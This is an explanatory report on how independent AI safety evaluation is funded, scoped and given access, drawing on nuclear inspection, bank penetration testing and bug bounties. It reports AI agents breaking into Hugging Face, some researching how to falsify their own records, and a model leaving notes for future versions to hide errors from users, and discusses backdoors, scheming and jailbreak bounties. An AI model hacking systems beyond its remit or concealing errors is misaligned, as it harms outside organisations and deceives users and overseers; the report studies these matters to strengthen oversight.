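In September 2026 Anthropic chose the first arrangement for its embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

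Anthropic pays Accenture directly but has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026) drew attention to the awkwardness of this in the headline *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's reason for going ahead was that the work was too urgent to wait for a better system. That is a fair reason to start, but it would be less persuasive if the arrangement were still in place in five years.

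The evaluation fee is probably a smaller problem than the money Accenture earns by helping customers adopt the models whose safety it is now evaluating. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to sell companies on Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A frightening report could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's, and no clause about the evaluation fee would change that.

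Accenture would fail the condition on other business in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which came out on the day of the announcement. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a well-known precedent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

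In Accenture's favour, it has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, whereas a ten-person evaluator might not. The agreement also leaves it free to work for other developers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so it has a reputation to protect. Reputation has some value even in corrupt markets. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that the more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more, but most of the auditing there was still inaccurate.

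### METR's refusal of payment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the financial terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from the non-profit Redwood Research spent parts of six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It needed this because it relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, which were very long and numbered well over a thousand.

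METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free tokens, the units by which developers charge for using a model. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR worked unpaid when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Free tokens are less corrupting than a fee because METR cannot pay salaries with them. If OpenAI had stopped providing them halfway through, the investigation would have suffered but nobody would have lost a job. METR still depends on being invited back, however. In a footnote, it admits that its work relies on good relations with developers and that it did not want to discourage them from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These worries affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but METR says it stands by its substantive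 conclusions.

Evaluators rarely admit this, and the admission makes the report more credible in some ways and less in others. The report was still harsh in places: it included the findings that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had researched how to falsify their own records. But readers cannot know which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

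Refusing fees is also expensive. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that METR has to compete with AI developers for people who can judge the developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments. If no evaluator could take a developer's money, someone else would have to pay those salaries, which would give donors much of the say in who the evaluators are.

### Philanthropic money and the charge against it

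METR's donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. As METR states it, this rule does not cover outside shareholders.

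Other evaluators depend more heavily on one donor. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists several grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving, including one of $8.5 million and one of $22.7 million. A donor that gives this much could force an organisation to shrink just by not renewing its grants.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that AI evaluation only looks independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money, he says, comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy, worked at a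 research centre with effective altruist funding, and directed an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

He then compares this structure to a hypothetical one in the oil industry. If investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that funded a group inspecting oil companies, few people would call the inspectors independent. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. He expects people to reply that particular donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former OpenAI staff have sold theirs. He answers that he is criticising the structure and how it looks to the public, so individuals' good intentions do not affect his argument.

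The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

A better reply than the ones Bak-Coleman anticipates is that donors have less power over an evaluator than developers do. A developer can drop an evaluator the week after a bad report. A foundation that dislikes a finding usually has to wait until a grant runs out, and an evaluator with twenty donors may barely notice the loss. The two motives in the charge also favor different findings. Someone protecting shares in an AI company would want mild reports, while someone convinced that AI may destroy humanity would expect alarming ones. Some donors may have both motives, and a report that a model is frighteningly capable can also serve as advertising. Still, it is hard to predict from the funding which way a given finding would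 lean, whereas it was easy in Gujarat.

This reply works much better for findings than for the choice of subject. Donors who worry about losing control of AI will pay for tests of whether AI can escape control, and fewer people will get paid to test whether a chatbot gives bad advice about benefits or treats some customers worse than others. Even if every resulting report is honest, Bak-Coleman has a point that more disclosure would not fully answer, because tests that are never run produce no reports. An evaluator could reduce the problem by taking no more than perhaps a fifth of its budget from any one donor and by seeking money from people with different worries. It should also publish its large donors' holdings in AI companies.

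### Pooled funds and compulsory fees

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they used, $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. A very large American company pays its financial auditor about as much. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would rotate after a set period.

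The proposed fund resembles the Gujarat pool, but it would select evaluators rather than draw them at random, and its money would come from the companies under test. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could convene the founding members and provide the first money. This suggestion calls for some caution, because the nuclear industry's own association picked Wackenhut to test its plants. AI developers compete with one another, but they all benefit from undemanding tests.

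The size and basis of the contribution also need revising. Anthropic alone expects to put an average of at least $200 million a year into its arrangement with Accenture, four times the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range, though that money is for building capacity as well as testing. A developer that rents its computers has little capital spending of its own, so a charge on all computing costs would be fairer. To keep a company from withdrawing after a bad report, the fund could collect three years' contributions in advance and require a year's notice.

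A compulsory fee prevents companies from withdrawing money from testers they dislike. US law, for example, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, through annual fees and hourly charges for licensing and inspections. But the fee does not protect the inspections from the government. In April 2026, the commissioners decided to let plants run their own mock attacks, which changed what the fees would pay for even though no plant had withdrawn any money. Hourly charges also give companies a reason to lobby for shorter inspections, so an AI regulator would do better to charge a flat fee.

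AI had no such fee in 2026. The accord that developers signed at the White House in September was voluntary, and NPR reported that no law required outside evaluations. At least one developer, Anthropic, had proposed pooled or state funding in June. Until a legislature acts, the most practical choice for an organiser is probably a fund that takes contributions from developers and donors but lets neither pick the evaluator.

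### How bug bounties pay

Bug bounties reverse the usual incentive to go easy on the developer, because testers earn money only by finding flaws. Bounties are a good way to get many people looking, but a poor way to find out how safe a model is. The number of flaws reported depends on the size of the prize and how many people take part, and nobody is paid for carefully showing that an attack does not work.

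The pay can also be low. If ten equally skilled teams each spend 100 hours chasing a single $25,000 prize, and there is a 50% chance that one of them wins, each team's expected pay is $1,250, or $12.50 an hour. Skilled testers with other work may stay away, and the rest have reason to try quick attacks first and give up early.

A developer that runs its own bounty decides which findings qualify, how serious they are and whether the tester may talk about them. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first attack that could get a model past ten safety questions on biology and chemistry, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the answers and the findings. Such an agreement can keep the public from learning even that somebody broke the safeguards. There are good reasons to keep a working recipe for dangerous biology secret, but they do not justify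 withholding that fact.

The most notorious abuse was by Uber. In 2016 two hackers stole its data on 57 million riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign non-disclosure agreements which falsely stated that they had taken no data. The public learned of the theft a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. The case is extreme because the hackers were extortionists, not honest testers. But an ordinary bounty also combines payment with a promise of silence, and an honest tester who needs the money may sign without much thought.

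An organiser can keep the useful part of a bounty by having an outside body hold the prize money and judge the entries. The tester should receive the prize for a valid flaw even if the developer disagrees with the judges, and should keep the right to publish after an agreed delay, leaving out details that would help an attacker. This kind of bounty works well alongside testing by a fixed-fee team, but should not replace it.

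### Contract terms

The main test needs a contract in which the evaluator earns the same amount whatever the result. An organiser could adapt the following wording, in which "the fund" means the outside body that holds the money:

- The fee is [amount]. The developer pays all of it to the fund before testing begins, and the fund pays the evaluator on the dates in the schedule.
- No fee, bonus, credit or promise of future work depends on what the evaluator finds. The fund may pay a bonus for accuracy, which a second team of the fund's choosing will measure by repeating a random sample of the tests.
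- The developer may not end this agreement because of a finding or a draft report. It may end the agreement only for a serious breach that an independent arbitrator has confirmed.
- If the developer withdraws for any other reason, the evaluator keeps the full fee and may publish its results so far, along with the fact that the developer withdrew.
- The developer supplies model credits worth [amount] at the start and may not cancel or restrict them until 60 days after publication.
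- The evaluator and its parent company do no other business with the developer during the test or in the 12 months before and after it.

The accuracy bonus does not break the rule against paying for findings, because the auditors in Gujarat earned it for matching the repeat measurements, whether the factory turned out to be clean or dirty. A developer will want to be able to halt a test that is doing real damage, such as an attack that has reached another company's computers. The contract can allow such a pause if the evaluator gets the lost time back.

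In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay upfront for their ratings. Duflo and colleagues mention the agreement but do not count it among reforms that fundamentally changed the incentives, since companies could still choose their agency. An AI developer that paid the whole fee in advance could likewise hire a friendlier evaluator for its next model, so the fund should choose that evaluator as well.

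## Setting a scope that the developer cannot narrow

An honest tester on a fixed fee can still produce a misleading report if the developer decides what the test covers. Scope means the models, harms and methods that a test covers and the time it allows. Narrowing the scope is the easiest way to make the results look better, because nobody has to falsify anything.

### How an accurate report can mislead

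Suppose a report states that testers sent a chatbot 500 harmful requests and that it refused 490 of them. That could be true of a chatbot that does a lot of harm. All 500 requests may have been about weapons, while most of its users ask about their health. If each request was a single message, nobody tried to lead the chatbot towards a bad answer over a long conversation. A careful reader can often find such gaps:

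| What the test left out | Why the result misleads | What to look for in the report |
|---|---|---|
| The released version | The developer may have changed the model or its instructions after the test | The exact version and the test dates, to compare with the release date |
| Most types of harm | Readers take a pass on weapons as a pass on everything | The number of attempts for each harm, including harms with none |
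| Long conversations | Some attacks work only after many messages | The typical and longest number of messages per attempt |
| One setting of the safeguards | With filters on, testers learn little about what the model could do without them; with filters off, they learn little about what users meet | Separate results for each setting |
| Enough time | Testers give up before they find the harder attacks | Hours per tester and attempts per task, including failures |

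Testing an unfinished model is often sensible because the developer still has time to fix it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gives outside evaluators early versions before release. For biology and computer security, it let them test models with and without safeguards. But a result for an early version should be followed by a second, shorter test on the version people use.

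The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the UK government, found in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of computer security. A poor score in one area therefore did not show that the model would be little help to an attacker in another. If results vary that much within one subject, passing a weapons test is very weak evidence that a model gives safe medical advice.

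Red-teamers need time partly because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The institute says its red-teamers usually test each scenario only once. If an attack works 5% of the time, a single attempt will miss it 95% of the time, and 20 attempts will still miss it about 36% of the time. A tester needs around 60 failed attempts in a row to be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%.

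The institute's quickest automated tests take a few days, and its most thorough ones take several weeks. Under the system it was piloting, a concerning result in a quick test triggers a deeper one. This saves effort, but if the quick test misses a danger, nobody runs the test that might have found it. The institute treats the reliability of the quick tests as an open question.

Readers can find some gaps that the report doesn't mention by comparing it with the developer's product page. If the developer advertises voice calls and support for 30 languages, but the testers typed everything in English, the report covers only a small part of the product.

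### How the nuclear regulator defines the attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides how strong an attack a nuclear plant must be able to repel. It writes a "design basis threat", which sets out the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. This definition also sets the limits on what attackers may do in mock attacks, so a plant cannot ask for weaker opponents.

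The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) examines how the NRC rewrote this definition after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC's threat specialists studied intelligence on terrorist groups and sent out a draft in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to the inclusion of several weapons and a violent attacker from the plant's own staff. It argued that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards.

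The specialists then cut the vehicle bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped several weapons. They kept the violent insider and one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The NRC's commissioners received the final draft in April. They removed that weapon and another, and let plants reduce the risk from insiders through background checks and similar measures.

GAO thought the process was generally logical but created the appearance of industry influence on the threat assessment. The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis. Its specialists had reasons, such as the rarity of very large vehicle bombs, and GAO did not show that these were false. But the same people had studied the intelligence while hearing the industry's objections, so an outsider could not tell which had changed their minds. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight,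 a watchdog group, told Congress that GAO had uncovered "inappropriate influence", a stronger charge than GAO made.

The commissioners had also relied on a judgement about what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, without setting criteria for it. A 1967 regulation exempted plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials said it was meant to address a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida, but by 2003 the industry was citing it as a reason to leave out particular weapons. Vague exclusions in an AI test could expand in the same way. If "attacks by sophisticated actors" are out of scope, a developer could eventually dismiss any successful attack by treating its success as proof of sophistication.

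GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria. In a letter to GAO, the NRC (2006) said that it had combined drafting and taking comments in 2003 to speed up the work, and had since gone back to drafting first. It rejected detailed criteria because they could restrict the commissioners' judgement.

GAO later recorded both recommendations as implemented. The NRC had arranged for its threat specialists to give senior managers an initial assessment before dealing with outside comments, and for another branch to evaluate those comments first. For the recommendation on criteria, GAO cited a March 2007 rule that clarified the exemption and added threats such as cyberattacks, which is rather less than the weighted list of factors GAO had asked for. The Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that Congress had also passed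 a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to consider 12 factors when it revised the threat, including attackers with detailed knowledge of a plant.

An organiser of AI red-teaming can copy this order of work fairly easily. People with no ties to the developer first write down who might misuse the model and how. The developer comments on cost and feasibility only after that, and the organiser publishes the original and revised versions with the reasons for each change. The NRC keeps the details of its threat description secret to avoid helping terrorists, but most of an AI test's scope can be published without helping an attacker.

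The NRC handled one exclusion well. When it left air attacks out of the definition, it said openly that defending against them was mainly the federal government's job. An AI organiser should likewise name whoever is responsible for each excluded risk, or admit that nobody is.

### Attack scenarios for European banks

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the bank proposes the scope, an outside company proposes the attacks, and a public authority checks both. Banks can use the framework to meet the EU's requirement for threat-led penetration tests.

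The bank first lists all its critical functions, such as payments to other banks. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025), it must give a written reason for including or excluding each one. It also sets "flags", the goals that the testers try to reach. For payments, a flag might be to show that the testers could steal money by changing the receiving account. The bank's management body should approve the scope document, and the authority then validates it.

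A threat intelligence provider from outside the bank studies who is likely to attack it and how. The provider drafts a broad set of scenarios that together cover every function in scope, and the participants meet to choose from these. The authority's test manager must approve the provider's final report before the testers turn it into an attack plan. The manager can refuse to recognise the test if the bank breaks the rules or does not conduct it "in the right spirit".

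A function can be in scope without anyone attacking it, because the chosen scenarios need not cover every function on the list. *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025), by the security company NVISO, points to a possible conflict between this and the EU's binding rules, which require the proposed scenarios to target every critical function in scope. The two may be compatible, since the binding rules concern the proposed scenarios and not the final selection. Either way, someone who reads only the scope document will overestimate how much the testers attacked. An AI report should therefore list separately what the testers were allowed to attack and what they did attack.

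The bank still has considerable influence because it drafts the scope and hires the intelligence provider, but the authority limits that influence because it can reject the bank's choices. A voluntary AI exercise has no such authority, so the organiser needs a contractual right to abandon the test and say why. AI exercises can more easily copy the use of a separate provider. For a medical chatbot, a patients' group and a few doctors could write the scenarios and leave the attacks to the testers, so they would not need to know how to attack a model.

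### Film spoilers as a stand-in for secrets

A wide scope is a problem when the public takes part, because an organiser can hardly invite hundreds of strangers to extract instructions for a weapon. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tried harmless substitutes in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the public red-teaming exercise, which ran online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join. Several of the people who wrote the paper work for Humane Intelligence, which ran the exercise with NIST, so their favourable verdict is partly on their own work.

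The participants attacked three language models in three scenarios, but NIST's summary of the pilot, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports seven applications from five organisations. The public exercise may have used only some of the applications, or several applications may have shared a model. A published list of the systems in each part of the test would have explained the difference.

In the full report, NIST (2025) reprints the instructions to the red-teamers, which explain what each scenario stood for:

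| Scenario | What testers tried to make the application do | The risk it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Give away the plot of a television series | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that broke the user's dietary rules | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | State false travel information confidently | Confident falsehoods in general |

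An application also failed if it held back information it should have given. This prevented a developer from doing well with a chatbot that refused to discuss television at all.

The spoiler task can show whether an application that people are trying to trick can withhold what its rules forbid and still answer other questions, and which tricks work. Since nobody gets hurt by learning how a series ends, anyone can take part and the organiser can publish every conversation.

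A spoiler test cannot show that the same developer's protections against weapons requests would hold. Developers train their models to refuse weapons requests and often add separate filters to detect them, but few would have worried about spoilers before ARIA. NIST's test packets defined the forbidden behaviour (NIST, 2024) and were also meant to help applicants build their safeguards, so the pilot tested defences prepared for a known task. A leaked plot also does not show whether a model knows anything useful about making a weapon.

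The meal planner seems the weakest of the three substitutes. An application that suggests a recipe with peanuts to someone who has mentioned a nut allergy has ignored what the user told it. Harmful bias is often the opposite problem, in which a model treats people differently because of something they never asked it to consider, such as a name or dialect.

The AI Security Institute accepts that testers sometimes need substitute tasks, but wants evidence from specialists that the substitutes are appropriate. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the validity of such tasks among the assumptions behind AI evaluations, and they think many of these assumptions cannot yet be justified well. An organiser could check a substitute by having a small vetted team try the same attacks on spoilers and, in private, on dangerous requests. If the attacks that succeed on one rarely succeed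 on the other, the spoiler results are weak evidence of how the model handles dangerous requests.

NIST's results are also good evidence that the choice of method matters. It tested applications with preset prompts, with red-teamers and with ordinary users, and scored the risk from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. These are its example results:

| Application and scenario | Preset prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use | Overall |
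|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. For each application, a different method found the most risk, and the overall score is the worst of the three methods' scores. Leaving out the preset prompts would have cut application C's overall score from 6.30 to 3.39 without any change to the application. For B, red-teaming alone would have missed the worst result, which came from ordinary users.

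ARIA's lead told AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals, that the programme was for research, not oversight or certification. That limit is sensible, and a developer that took part should not advertise its score as a safety certificate. In the pilot, NIST also asked its red-teamers whether they had produced harmful output outside the scenario and, if so, what it was. This question deserves wider use because it takes almost no effort to ask and catches harms that the scope's author did not think of.

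### What two bounties covered

Bug bounties usually have a much narrower scope. To win OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty, a tester needed a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten questions, starting from a fresh chat and without setting off the company's moderation. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for attacks on the filters that protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It wanted only attacks that were "universal", meaning that they worked on many questions, and that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

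Both companies had good reason to concentrate on these attacks, since one prompt that defeats every safeguard is especially dangerous and easy to pass on. But the prizes did not cover bad medical advice, bias, leaks of private data or encouragement of self-harm, and they gave testers little reason to report an attack that worked on a single question. Each company also chose the model, the subject and the definition of success. If nobody had won, a company could accurately have said that no participant found a universal attack on that subject in the time allowed, but it would have been misleading to say that experts had failed to break its model.

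### Testing the developer's own claims

Another way to set the scope is to start from the developer's claims about its model. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for scheming (a model hiding its aims from the people overseeing it), wants outsiders either to assess a model's training or to verify the developer's safety claims. It argues that testing only the final model will not be enough to detect scheming, so verifying a claim about scheming might require access to training records as well as the chatbot.

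Testing a developer's own claims has two advantages. Testers know what would count as a failure of a claim such as "the model does not help novices make biological weapons", and the developer cannot easily call a test of its own claim irrelevant. OpenAI similarly describes its outside assessments as confirming or adding to the evidence for its claims. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could retrain it to become highly dangerous in areas such as biology or computer security. It asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than repeat them, because few others had the equipment. The reviewers got OpenAI to change some of its methods, but OpenAI had still chosen the question.

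The method's weakness is that it tests only the claims a developer makes, so it could reward developers for promising less. A company that made a careful promise about how its chatbot treats teenagers in distress would face a test on the subject, but a company that said nothing about it would not.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that they have considered all the important threats. An organiser could go further by drawing up its own list of harms and asking the developer to make a claim about each. If the developer answered "we make no claim", the organiser would publish that answer and still test for the harm if it was serious enough. The AI Security Institute says that outside evaluations get their legitimacy partly from the freedom to choose which risks to examine.

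### A scope statement for a health chatbot

The following one-page statement is for an invented chatbot, HealthChat, which a developer supplies to a chain of clinics. It includes written reasons, a feature taken from the European banks' scope document, and adds the name of whoever asked for each exclusion.

- Question: Can a patient, or someone trying to misuse the service, get a response from HealthChat that is likely to cause serious harm?
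- System: HealthChat 3.2, the version that patients are using on 1 March, with the clinics' own instructions. Testers attack it with all filters on, then repeat a sample of the attacks with the filters off.
- Harms: wrong doses, missed emergencies, advice to stop necessary treatment, encouragement of self-harm, disclosure of another patient's data, and worse advice for some groups of patients. Two doctors, a pharmacist and a patients' representative wrote this list before the developer commented on it.
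- Methods: single messages, conversations of up to 40 messages, and uploaded photographs, in English and Spanish.
- Time: 12 testers work 60 hours each, or 720 hours in all. Each of the six harms gets at least 80 hours, which leaves 240 for the testers' own ideas. Testers try every promising attack at least 20 times.

| Requested exclusion | Who asked | Reason given | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
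| The live appointment system | Developer | An attack could cancel real appointments | Accepted: testers attack a copy with invented patients |
| Other languages | Organiser | It has no medically trained testers who speak them | Accepted: the report makes no claim about them |
| Photographs | Developer | The feature is new and still improving | Refused: patients already use it |
| Biological weapons | Organiser | The test needs specialists and secure handling | Accepted: the report states whether anyone else has tested this |

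Changes during the test:

- Anyone involved may propose a change in writing. The organiser decides within two working days, and the developer has no veto.
- The organiser may add to the scope for any good reason, but may remove something only if testing it would endanger people or other organisations' systems.
- If the developer changes the model or its filters, testers report the results for each version separately. They repeat every successful attack and a random fifth of the failed ones on the new version.
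- The report includes the original scope and a log of every proposed change, with the date, the person who asked, the reason, the decision and the number of flaws already found in that area.

The refused request stays in the table so that readers can see which part of the product the developer would have preferred to leave untested. The log also gives the number of flaws found, so if the developer asks to drop questions about doses two days after testers have found eleven dosing errors, readers will see both facts together.

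European banks have more say over changes than this. According to NVISO, changing a planned scenario into a new one during a TIBER-EU test requires everyone involved to agree. That is reasonable when testers are attacking live payment systems, but it would give an AI developer a veto over any line of attack that the testers discovered during the test. The developer of HealthChat can still object, and an objection about patients' safety should succeed. The testers can use some of their 240 unassigned hours for new lines of attack, so that these do not take time away from the six harms on the list.

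## Getting access to the model and to the company

The HealthChat testers plan to repeat some of their attacks with the filters off, and only the developer can switch the filters off. Most thorough tests at some point require something that the developer could refuse to provide. Even testers who choose their own targets and grade their own results cannot answer a question if the evidence is on a server they can't access.

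### What testers can learn at each level of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how far evaluators can get into the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It then combines these into three levels of access.

At Access Level 1, or black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. They can also turn off the filters and try versions of the model that the developer never trained to refuse. Access Level 2, or grey-box access, lets them retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers. Access Level 3, or white-box access, gives them access to the model's internal workings, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the developer's full internal test reports.

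The taxonomy has no level for talking to staff, and it counts testing the public product as no access before release. With those two added, there are five kinds of access, and each is the only practical way to answer certain questions:

| Access | Place in the taxonomy | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Below Level 1 | What can an ordinary user get the product to do today? |
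| Interface with safeguards removed | Level 1 | Does the model fail to write malware because it can't, or because a safeguard stops it? |
| Model internals | Partly Level 2, fully Level 3 | Does the model have a hidden trigger that no tester has typed? |
| Training records | A little at Level 1, most at Level 3 | Did training reward the model for hiding its mistakes? |
| Staff interviews | None | Did anyone warn against the release, and what happened next? |

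The public interface gives testers the least information about the model, but only there can they test exactly what customers use. Anyone with an account can also repeat the test. Apart from the filters, the main drawback is that limits on the number of prompts may prevent testers from making enough attempts.

Removing a model's safeguards lets testers tell whether it can't do a task or is refusing to. If a chatbot won't help a tester write a program that steals passwords, a filter may have blocked the request, the model may have learned to refuse, or it may be unable to write the program. Testers can narrow down the explanation with a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. If specialists still can't get a working program out of it, the model probably can't write one.

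Access to a model's internals can save a tester tens of thousands of attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its answer to a dangerous request with a particular phrase of agreement. A tester who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that phrase at least once. A tester at Level 2 needs only one run to read the phrase's log-probability, which is the logarithm of the chance that the model gives to a piece of text. In this case it is −9.21, the natural logarithm of 0.0001. This figure covers only that phrase, and the model might agree in other words.

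At Level 3, testers can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, and change them to see how the output changes. This helps them look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only when a certain word appears. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would be very hard to find through prompts alone, even for an evaluator who had the whole training dataset. But most of the evidence for these white-box methods comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a developer's closed model.

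Training records show how a model came to behave as it does. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. A red team might catch the finished model doing this, but finding out whether training encouraged it requires reading the training transcripts and checking which ones earned a reward.

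Staff can tell an evaluator about things nobody wrote down, such as a test that a team dropped because the results were confusing. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An employee's recollection is weaker evidence than a record, but the evaluator often learns from it which record to ask for.

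Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues believe that their three levels of access match three standards in the Code, though they accept that others can read the Code differently. They also point out that the parts of access depend on each other. For example, an evaluator with only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

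Developers have real reasons to limit access. An outsider with log-probabilities can work out some details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry one company's ideas to another, even without meaning to. Attackers also target evaluators. On 31 August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

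The developer can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators work on it through an interface, with temporary accounts and a log of what they open. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for the leading developers. An organiser will have a stronger case if it starts with the question it wants to answer and asks for the lowest level of access needed to answer it.

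### Resident inspectors at US reactors

Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants probably have the fullest access that any outsider has to a dangerous industry. The NRC, which regulates the plants, began posting inspectors in the late 1970s, and a plant usually has at least two. They work there every day. They visit the control room, read the plant's reports of new problems, sit in on meetings and watch maintenance.

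Federal regulations require a nuclear plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors still have to follow the rules on security and radiation. The owner must also make sure that nobody warns the staff that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks for it.

People who see each other every day tend to become friends, so the NRC limits how close an inspector can get to a plant's staff. It has long moved inspectors to another site after seven years at most, and it expects them to keep some social distance from the staff. Inspectors, their spouses and their young children also may not own shares in companies that run reactors.

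Even this much access does little good if the people who have it don't know which problems matter. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant, and they could have seen the evidence whenever the reactor was shut down. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections had given it inaccurate and incomplete information, and that the agency had not regarded this kind of corrosion as an immediate danger.

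AI developers have borrowed the idea of employee-level access without the law that guarantees it at nuclear plants, so an embedded AI evaluator is there only by the developer's invitation. A plant that locked out a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector would be breaking a federal regulation, and the NRC could ultimately shut it down. The NRC also employs the inspectors and decides where to send them.

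### The five conditions in the September letter

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give them "employee-like access". Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, whose rules on ownership and payment came up earlier. It sets out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and have full editorial control over their reports.
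2. Developers bring in several organisations and encourage them to report disagreements, including those with the developer's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers limit confidentiality agreements and let evaluators speak promptly to the board without a filter. Developers finish any redacting within a limited time, and redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
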